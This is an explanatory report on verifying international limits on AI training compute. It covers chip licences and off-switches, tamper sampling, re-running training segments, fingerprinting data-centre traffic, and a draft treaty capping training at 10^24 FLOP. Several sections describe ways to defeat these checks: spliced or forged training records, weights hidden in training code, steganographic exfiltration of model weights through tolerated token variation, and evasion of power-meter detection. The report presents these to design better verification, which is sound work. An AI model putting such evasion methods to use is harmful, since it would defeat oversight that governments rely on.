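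Expiring licences are also the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely, as Petrie and colleagues point out. An owner controls the chip's connections and can block a signal ordering it to stop, but cannot forge a licence renewal, so the regulator can shut down the chip by letting its licence run out.

Licences can take too long to expire. If they lasted three months, a government that abandoned an agreement just after renewing them could use its chips freely for that time. Ten thousand H100s could finish three training runs of 10^25 FLOP before the licences ran out. Shorter licences would reduce this period but create more work for operators. With a basic licence, the regulator also can only stop a chip entirely, and cannot allow weather forecasting while forbidding a large training run on the same machine.

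Petrie has separately designed an off-switch made of thousands of small licence-checking circuits spread across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each circuit would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari, so ten thousand would add less than 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against tampering.

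Limits on the links between chips would restrict the size of a cluster without the regulator having to examine its computations. One proposal would permit fast connections only within an authorised group of chips and hold all others below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 on an H100's fast links. But Ansari cites research showing that large training runs can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and the machines in one distributed run synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has published a limit that would prevent frontier training and still permit other large scientific computations.

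### What is ready now

Ansari's April 2026 review sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Some appear more than once in the table because different versions have different ratings.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; software that recognises training runs, if operators cooperate; electricity monitoring; customs data; physical inspections; refusal of cloud access; export controls; compulsory reporting of large runs |
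| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; recognition of training runs that operators try to disguise; location pings; chip registers; attestation with existing commercial features; limits on links outside the chip; controls on chip factories and their equipment |
| Needs research and development | FLOP counters in the chip; attestation of whole training runs; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEG records; attestation that resists governments; off-switches in the chip; remote shut-off; licences enforced by hardware |
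| Speculative | Joint authorisation of a training run by several parties; limits on links built into the chip; political acceptance of remote shut-off |

Everything in the top row works without a new part in the chip. The ratings are one researcher's assessment of published work, so companies or governments may secretly be further ahead. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described work on a prototype made from ordinary components for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements.

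### When the owner is a government

A government can use a specialised laboratory to attack chips it legally owns. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say the cost per chip is difficult to estimate. Existing high-security enclosures protect small processors that handle secret keys. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the casing.

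To make tampering detectable, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips, cameras monitor the racks, and each chip keep a log of when it was switched off. Ansari supports this approach because a laboratory can take apart a few chips, but taking apart thousands would be impractical even for a government. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips, so the approach works well for enforcing a training cap. It is much less effective at protecting model weights because breaking a single device may be enough to extract a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

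Altering chips in the factory would avoid the problem of scale. Aarne and Petrie therefore want joint supervision of production and detailed examination of about one finished device in 1,000. If examiners test a fraction p of all devices, their chance of picking at least one of n altered devices is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one device in 1,000, the chance is 63% if 1,000 devices have been altered and above 99.99% if 10,000 have. Picking an altered device helps only if the examiners can recognise that it has been altered.

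A weakness in the approved design would be harder to find, because every chip would have it and still match the plans. Publishing the design helps but may not be enough, because people have speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest having experts from rival states justify every design choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. In their illustration, this might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10%. Using two processors is a stronger safeguard than publication because neither bloc has to trust the other's processor, although both would still need to trust the enclosure.

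### Old chips and Chinese chips

Any agreement would have to deal with the chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all leading designs. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the new chips made the old ones useless for frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Even then, the old chips would matter to any agreement with a fixed threshold, because they could still do the same training runs as today.

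In reply, the designers propose retrofitting existing machines. The most promising place for the new parts is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own cards to servers with Nvidia chips, so a replacement is possible in principle. Seals and cameras would substitute for a factory-made enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the new parts fit in easily. However, large cloud companies would have to replace networking equipment they have customised, and an attacker can separate an added part from the AI chip more easily than a built-in one.

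Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. It could cover most chips, because a fairly small number of companies own the vast majority. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, which they consider too scattered to support a large secret cluster. They also accept that a census could not prove that a government had no hidden data centre. Retrofits could bring declared data centres under the rules years earlier, but would therefore miss any undeclared ones.

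Petrie and Aarne estimate that a research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large data centre. The schedule is the greater problem. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. That date looks unachievable without a manufactured version in 2026. AI coding tools may shorten the software work but will do little to speed up the replacement of chips already in data centres. Ansari estimates that the current concentration of chipmaking, which makes it practical to impose such features, could end between about 2032 and 2036.

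Chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies are already outside the reach of an American mandate. According to Ansari, assessments of China's chip industry range from "generations behind" in important equipment to near parity with recent Western designs. Technically, flexHEG could accommodate Chinese chips fairly well. An interlock monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip, and adapting it requires little knowledge of the chip's internal design, so engineers could fit one to a Huawei chip without learning many of Huawei's secrets. Chinese firms could also manufacture the guarantee processor themselves from the public design.

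None of this gives Beijing a reason to agree, and agreeing would require it to admit foreign inspectors to its chip factories. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement later by producing new ones without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie reply that such an exit would be gradual and give the others time to react. This is true if inspectors or intelligence agencies can see what the factories produce. Otherwise, a government could secretly stockpile these chips before announcing its departure.

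### Who controls the updates

Because the rules are software, power over them belongs to whoever holds the keys that sign updates. A guarantee processor can require valid signatures from any k of n authorised parties before it installs an update. Aarne and Petrie outline a basic scheme:

- New rules need the signatures of all the approvers, a small group of major states or blocs.
- Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then stops working unless its owner has installed a new one.
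- If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others. A majority could not, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. But it also lets any approver block a fix. A government that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the update that would correct the flaw, while its rivals remained bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this could make the scheme unacceptable to major states.

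Governments could also abuse extensions. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and privately extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two governments could withhold theirs and make demands of the third.

Governments might also jointly misuse the system against companies or weaker states. The designers offer several protections. In the 2024 version, no information leaves a device without the owner's permission and review, which partly addresses the concern about hidden surveillance that China raised over Nvidia's chips. A permanent minimum set of rights could let small clusters run any computation, whatever the approvers decided later, but nobody could reliably correct a mistake in a permanent rule. Petrie and colleagues also considered limits on what future updates may contain, but judged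 them probably infeasible in early versions. Multilateral approval therefore protects well against one government acting alone but poorly against approvers who agree to abuse their power.

The most complete protection against abuse is to leave enforcement out of the chip. Owners would supply signed records, and other governments would respond to a breach or a refusal with sanctions or by dropping their own commitments. Nobody could shut down another country's chips through the system. A government that discovered cheating could also respond immediately, without first unlocking its own chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this would probably make an agreement based on verification more stable than one with rules enforced inside the chip.

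A simple model of two rivals supports the idea that such agreements can last. In the model, both would keep an agreement if breaking it first gave at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth only moderately more than the present balance of power, around 1.5 times as much. A rough calculation shows that this result is sensitive to the value placed on victory. If the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. Counting catastrophe as worse than defeat favours keeping the agreement. But if a government valued victory at 2, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.35, making it the better choice unless that government also considered catastrophe much worse than defeat.

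## Checking a data centre's work without trusting its chips

Governments can rely on a rule built into a chip only as far as they trust the chip, and rival governments may never fully trust one another's hardware. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to check a data centre from outside, without changing its AI chips. Inspectors would record what enters and leaves the site, ask the operator to explain it, and repeat a small part of the work on other machines. The operator of each declared data centre would have to keep records and produce them on request. These checks can't stop a computation, so other governments would have to respond to any breach.

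### Record, declare and re-run

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Devices on the cables into and out of the site compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself and declares which programs, models and data produced it.
3. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which hashes it again. If the two hashes agree, this is the original data.
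5. The facility re-runs the declared work and compares its results with the recorded ones.

A hash used in this way is a cryptographic commitment. It commits the operator to a set of records without revealing them, so the operator cannot rewrite them after learning which ones the inspector wants. The operator could still refuse to hand over the data, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could define refusal as a breach in itself.

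Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying treaties by re-running parts of a model's training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into the chips occasionally saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and the developer keeps a hashed record of the training run. Inspectors re-run the training between two checkpoints and accept the record if their result is close enough to the second checkpoint. The design still relies on the chips to save genuine copies, which is why later proposals move the recording to separate devices.

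*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, divides each run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. The scientist records the weights at the start and end of each segment and the data used in between. They then publish one hash for a whole batch of segments. A public source generates a random number only after the hash is published, and that number selects which segments to check. The scientist can then delete the records of the other segments, which saves a lot of storage.

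The formula for finding altered chips in a factory sample applies here too. If the inspector re-runs a fraction s of all segments and the operator has forged k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^k. If the inspector re-runs 1% of the segments, that chance is about 95% when 300 are forged (1 − 0.99^300), 26% when 30 are forged, and 1% when only one is forged.

The formula assumes that each segment has the same independent chance of selection and that the operator cannot predict which segments will be checked. It also assumes that a re-run always exposes a forged segment and that the records cover everything the machines did. Random selection is easy to arrange, but the last two conditions are much harder to ensure.

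### Forged training records

A developer who wanted to hide how it had trained a model could submit the record of a run that never happened. Re-running the declared steps shows whether they lead to the declared result, but a forger might construct steps that do so without having trained the model that way. In a simple forgery called splicing, the developer joins the records of two different runs, so that every segment is genuine except the one at the join. Re-running a 1% sample of the segments would almost certainly miss that one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that take little computation and can be run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

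Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed two stronger tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In the first, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose an order that leads to a result prepared beforehand. The second test relies on the tendency of a model to do unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint doesn't do unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it, the training record is suspect. In experiments, these methods caught every attack known from earlier research on proving that a training run took place.

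Baker and colleagues caution that such experiments have been limited. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates data as it learns, which is common in the rounds that use rewards.

A forger could also hide the trick in the program. The supposed training code might read finished weights from a file labelled "data" and copy them into the model. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would accept only code with the structure of ordinary training:

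W₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights after step i, and gᵢ is the gradient, the adjustment that training calculates from the model's errors on a batch of data. The update rule u must be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code, which leaves little room for a prepared set of weights. The facility can also calculate the gradients with its own function and compare them. Nobody has proved that these defences are complete, so a new kind of forgery could still go undetected.

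### Why identical runs give different numbers

An honest operator can fail a comparison too, because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and rounds the answer back to 1,000. Adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

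A tiny numerical difference can change a model's text a lot. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that the difference can change which token scores highest, and the model then bases everything it writes afterwards on a different text.

Checks on training usually allow some tolerance for differences between the re-run and the record. *SciCheck* measures the distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the training segment. *OVIG* (2026) covers cases where the inspector has a different type of chip. It re-runs the segment with the same data order, random seeds and other settings, so that only the chip differs. In some experiments by Choi and colleagues, the variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating.

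Inspectors can check a model's answers by fixing the random seed and testing whether a trusted copy of the model would have chosen each token. *DiFR* (2025) used this method to detect a provider that had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. The method distinguished the compressed version from the original almost perfectly using no more than 300 tokens.

Operators can also prevent the variation by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this, but it gives engineers less freedom in how they divide work among chips. *LLM-42* proposes a method with less overhead, which generates text at normal speed, checks it in a fixed order and redoes any part that doesn't match. Exact repetition matters for a treaty because a cheat can hide information in whatever variation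 the inspector tolerates.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the site

The most detailed design for the recording step comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They would put a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between the AI machines and the outside world, to stop the results of secret work from leaving unnoticed. The inspector worries that the operator will smuggle messages past the device. The operator worries that the device will pass secrets to the inspector. The design lets each side watch the other's parts:

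- The inspector's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hashes out through an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the operator a copy of the light, so the operator can confirm that nothing except the correct hashes went out.
- A component called a warden overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a code, such as port numbers. The replacements must be random, and neither side may choose them. Each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two.
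- The warden also holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in ordinary software, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. The components are more mature than the simulation. Stock exchanges already use devices that record and time-stamp every message, and other researchers have tested traffic-cleaning hardware at 100 gigabits per second.

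The costs are estimates too. A site with 100,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips might produce 200 million tokens per second. If it sent each token in a separate 200-byte message, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. This excludes the servers and staff needed to run the archive, but sending tokens in groups would greatly reduce the storage needed. The number of checks need not grow with the traffic. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

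The worst leak is through the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much apparent randomness remains once the seed is fixed. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a re-run. At a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips run at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. Perfectly repeatable software would close the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed. Other channels are far smaller. Fake hardware failures, for example, could carry about one kilobit a day.

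The gateway does not limit hidden messages coming in, and inspectors would have to check separately for radio links or signals sent through power lines. The gateway also can't prevent secret work whose results stay inside the building. A developer could train a forbidden model there, use it on site for research, and send out only a few short conclusions.

### Accounting for the machines' time

Ruling out secret work inside a declared site again requires compute accounting, which compares the declared jobs with the chips' full capacity. Without a guarantee processor to supply the figures, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating them:

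chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Running 10,000 H100s for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a declared run of 10^25 FLOP would take 6.9 million chip-hours, which appears to account for nearly all of that time. But if the operator had secretly reached 50%, the run would have taken only 5.6 million, leaving 1.6 million chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

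Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming high utilisation, but then an honest operator with less efficient software would appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues propose giving such operators technical help, which could be awkward between rivals. They conclude that checks from outside the chip suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much. The amount that would not matter shrinks as developers learn to do more with less computing.

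Electricity meters can narrow the gap. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among declared user requests if the chips were training in step with one another. The best evasion the study tried escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day of monitoring, and it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to the current that feeds the chips.

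### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, whose working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, place these methods in a larger scheme for computing that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. They describe six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Hard to secure against a state |
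| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | A comparison of declared work with power use | Imprecise, and needs a secure facility |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie well |
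| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation | Hard for other countries to check |

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers together would catch one another's failures. But the technical layers are not entirely separate. Network taps and sensors both need a secure place to analyse their data, and a flaw in a shared facility could undermine both.

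The layers based on people need the least preparation. A large violation would probably need help from some of a developer's staff. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Under the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues describe, a company would regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby office secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. Employees could help without knowing of any violation, by checking whether the official declaration matches their own work. This evidence may weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know what a company is training.

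### A data centre that both sides have verified

Re-running requires a place where the inspector can trust the machines and the operator can trust that no data will escape. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each declared data centre install hardware built only to produce commitments about the computations there. Programs agreed in advance would then examine the data behind those commitments in a neutral data centre of the kind that the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggested. Neither side could read the other's data, and only the result of each check would leave the building.

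Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals might divide control of such a facility. The inspector supplies, secures and runs the computers. The inspected party supervises their use, controls every outside connection, blocks radio signals and searches staff for storage devices as they leave.

An exact re-run works best on the same type of chip that did the original work, but if the inspected country made that chip, the chip could contain a hidden function that confirms false results. The inspector could instead have the code converted to run on its own chips and accept results that match approximately. It could also imitate the foreign chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

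Harack and colleagues tested their proposals against the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses. On those assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

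### What the operator gives away

An inspector who sees only hashes can still tell how busy the site is from the timing and volume of its traffic, and how much power it uses from sensors. This could be sensitive if an intelligence agency shares the building, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other secret equipment.

The inspector cannot reverse a hash but can sometimes guess what produced it. If each hash covers a standard message containing one token, and the model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the inspector can hash all 200,000 possible messages and find the one that matches. Longer messages are harder to guess because each added token multiplies the number of possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector with one specialised chip could guess almost seven tokens of ordinary text in a month, so they recommend putting at least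 ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

The stored data is a bigger liability. Re-running a model's answers requires the users' prompts, and some companies promise certain customers not to keep any. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose hashes without seeing the contents, so that the operator has to keep only the selected records. The operator might keep records for only a few days, and large customers could store their own. Each option reduces the risk of a leak, but a short storage period leaves less time to investigate a suspicion that arises later.

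Sealed computation protects the data during the check. Many recent AI chips offer "confidential computing", a commercial form of the trusted execution environment. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any organisation revealing its data to the others. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but, like the UN board, doubts it could protect secrets from a determined state.

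A neutral data centre adds physical security for those cases. It could also protect the inspector's secrets, which matters when the parties use it to test a model with questions that contain dangerous knowledge. The protection is strongest if each check returns only a yes or no. When the answer is unclear, a human inspector may need to look more closely, and every further detail released to them reduces the operator's secrecy.

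### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues estimate that narrow devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. The devices can use older, simpler components from factories where both sides can watch production. If one has a flaw, the parties can replace it without replacing the AI chip. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

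Chip-based designs are more precise because they can record a computation directly, while outside devices have to infer it. The guarantee processor falls between the two, and Baker and colleagues class it as a network tap.

A complete system could take longer than the several months estimated for the devices. A tap inside a cluster could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to discard most of the data and keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Precise power measurements might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total, and the secure facilities for re-running computations don't yet exist.

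*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a sceptical essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that current prototypes would not slow down a determined developer because they leave about 1% of a model's output unexplained. Nobody had demonstrated the stronger versions the author thought necessary, although the author later added that they were probably feasible at short notice.

A small trial would settle some of this. Cankaya and colleagues think that one server running a model, one gateway and one server checking the work would represent a full-scale site fairly well. They expect the trial to cost about as much as a few engineers working for a few months, and they want security specialists to attack the system it produces.

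## A draft treaty that caps training compute

Recording devices and repeated calculations can show what a data centre did, but a treaty also has to set limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a 15-article draft treaty built around a ban on training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The institute is an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, which is much narrower than the White House's use of the term.

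Article I forbids the parties from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory develop it. Nobody could check compliance with this ban directly, just as nobody could directly check compliance with a rule that models must be safe. Article II therefore treats any unauthorised training run above the compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developer argues that its model is harmless.

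### Three limits on training

The draft sets a lower cap for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect:

| | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Needs approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Free of oversight | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Up to 10^22 FLOP |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of their developers had published the weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop large improvements. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They deliberately set the cap low, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the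 frontier when they wrote.

Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer must show inspectors its training code and data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, present at the site, must then both approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body created by the treaty can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It can also allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing.

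This requirement would cover training runs that are small by current standards. Ten thousand H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about 42 minutes, so an American company would need a Chinese official's signature for jobs that its engineers now start without anyone's approval.

### Gathering the chips and checking their use

Article V requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% efficiency, which shortens these times to one week and two years.

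Companies would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors inside, while owners of small clusters would move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

Each government would have 120 days to find and gather all its clusters. The timeline in the draft's appendix suggests that this is too short. Governments would be monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they could take up to two years to reach the smallest. Most chips are in a few large sites, so the early steps would still cover most of the world's capacity.

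Article VI applies the same approach to new chips. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need specific approval even between parties, because a country could join, build up its own industry and then leave. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

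Under Article VII, inspectors would work continuously at the declared sites, using cameras, power and network measurements, repeated calculations and, later, mechanisms inside the chips. If these methods could not show that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would have to keep checking that they stayed off. The treaty would therefore not have to wait for better technology, but operators could lose the use of legal machines because nobody had yet built a good enough monitor.

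Scher and colleagues expect most shutdowns to be avoidable because training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model. Limiting a site to slow cables could therefore prevent training while still letting it serve users. That difference is shrinking as developers learn to train over slow connections. Article VII also permits less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably refuse to sign without that concession, but their rivals would worry about those sites most.

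### Limits on research

Researchers could still find ways to get more out of the same compute under a cap, so Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

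To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Groups this small can be tracked, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

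### Violations, withdrawal and states outside

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Any party could ask another to explain suspicious activity, and the other would have five days to respond. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The Council could also demand more monitoring, require a country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

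The consensus rule is a serious flaw because it would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and leaving them free to use their own intelligence services. It also protects whistleblowers, cancels secrecy contracts that would silence them and obliges parties to offer them asylum. These provisions would help each power discover cheating by the other, but the Council still could not formally condemn it.

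Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" without anyone's consent if there is credible evidence that any country is working towards superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first unless time is short. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate for strikes that meet these requirements.

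Scher and colleagues make the threat explicit because they think this deters better than implying it. But a state that never joined has promised nothing and might well treat a strike as the start of a war. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far the right permits a country to strike first. The threat is also much more credible against a small country than against either member of the Council, since both have nuclear weapons.

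A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them under supervision. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse, and the authors admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave these out of the draft.

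### How the height of the cap changes the search

Other proposals set very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier plans whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight newer proposals, four of which specify caps: the Scher draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

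| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The proposals also differ in which compute they cover. Aguirre includes the compute that went into a larger model if that model supplied training data for a smaller one, so that a developer can't avoid the cap by doing most of the work in one model and passing the results to another. He would also limit the speed of running any model to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The Scher draft has no such limit. It reflects the view that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. Less than a year later,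 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies were asking for ways to pace automated AI development, so that view may already be out of date.

The thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP determines how large a secret data centre would have to be before it mattered. Suppose again that each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them deliver 4 × 10^18, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. To reach 10^27 they need about eight years. The table applies the same calculation to other sites:

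| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A violator willing to train for a year would thus need about 80 H100s to exceed the lowest of these caps and about 80,000 to exceed the highest. Inspectors would be looking for a small server room under the lowest cap and for some of the largest buildings in the AI industry under the highest.

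### What can stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to human survival. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. A treaty can fail to achieve this in three ways:

- Escape: chips at a monitored site do forbidden work.
- Uncontrolled acquisition: new chips never reach a monitored site.
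- Hidden capacity: chips that already exist remain at a site that nobody has declared.

They found that the eight proposals focus most on escape, but they consider escape manageable even under a low cap, because inspectors who know where the chips are can have the power cut in the worst case. They also consider uncontrolled acquisition manageable for now, because governments could halt chip production if tracking failed. One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the final packaging.

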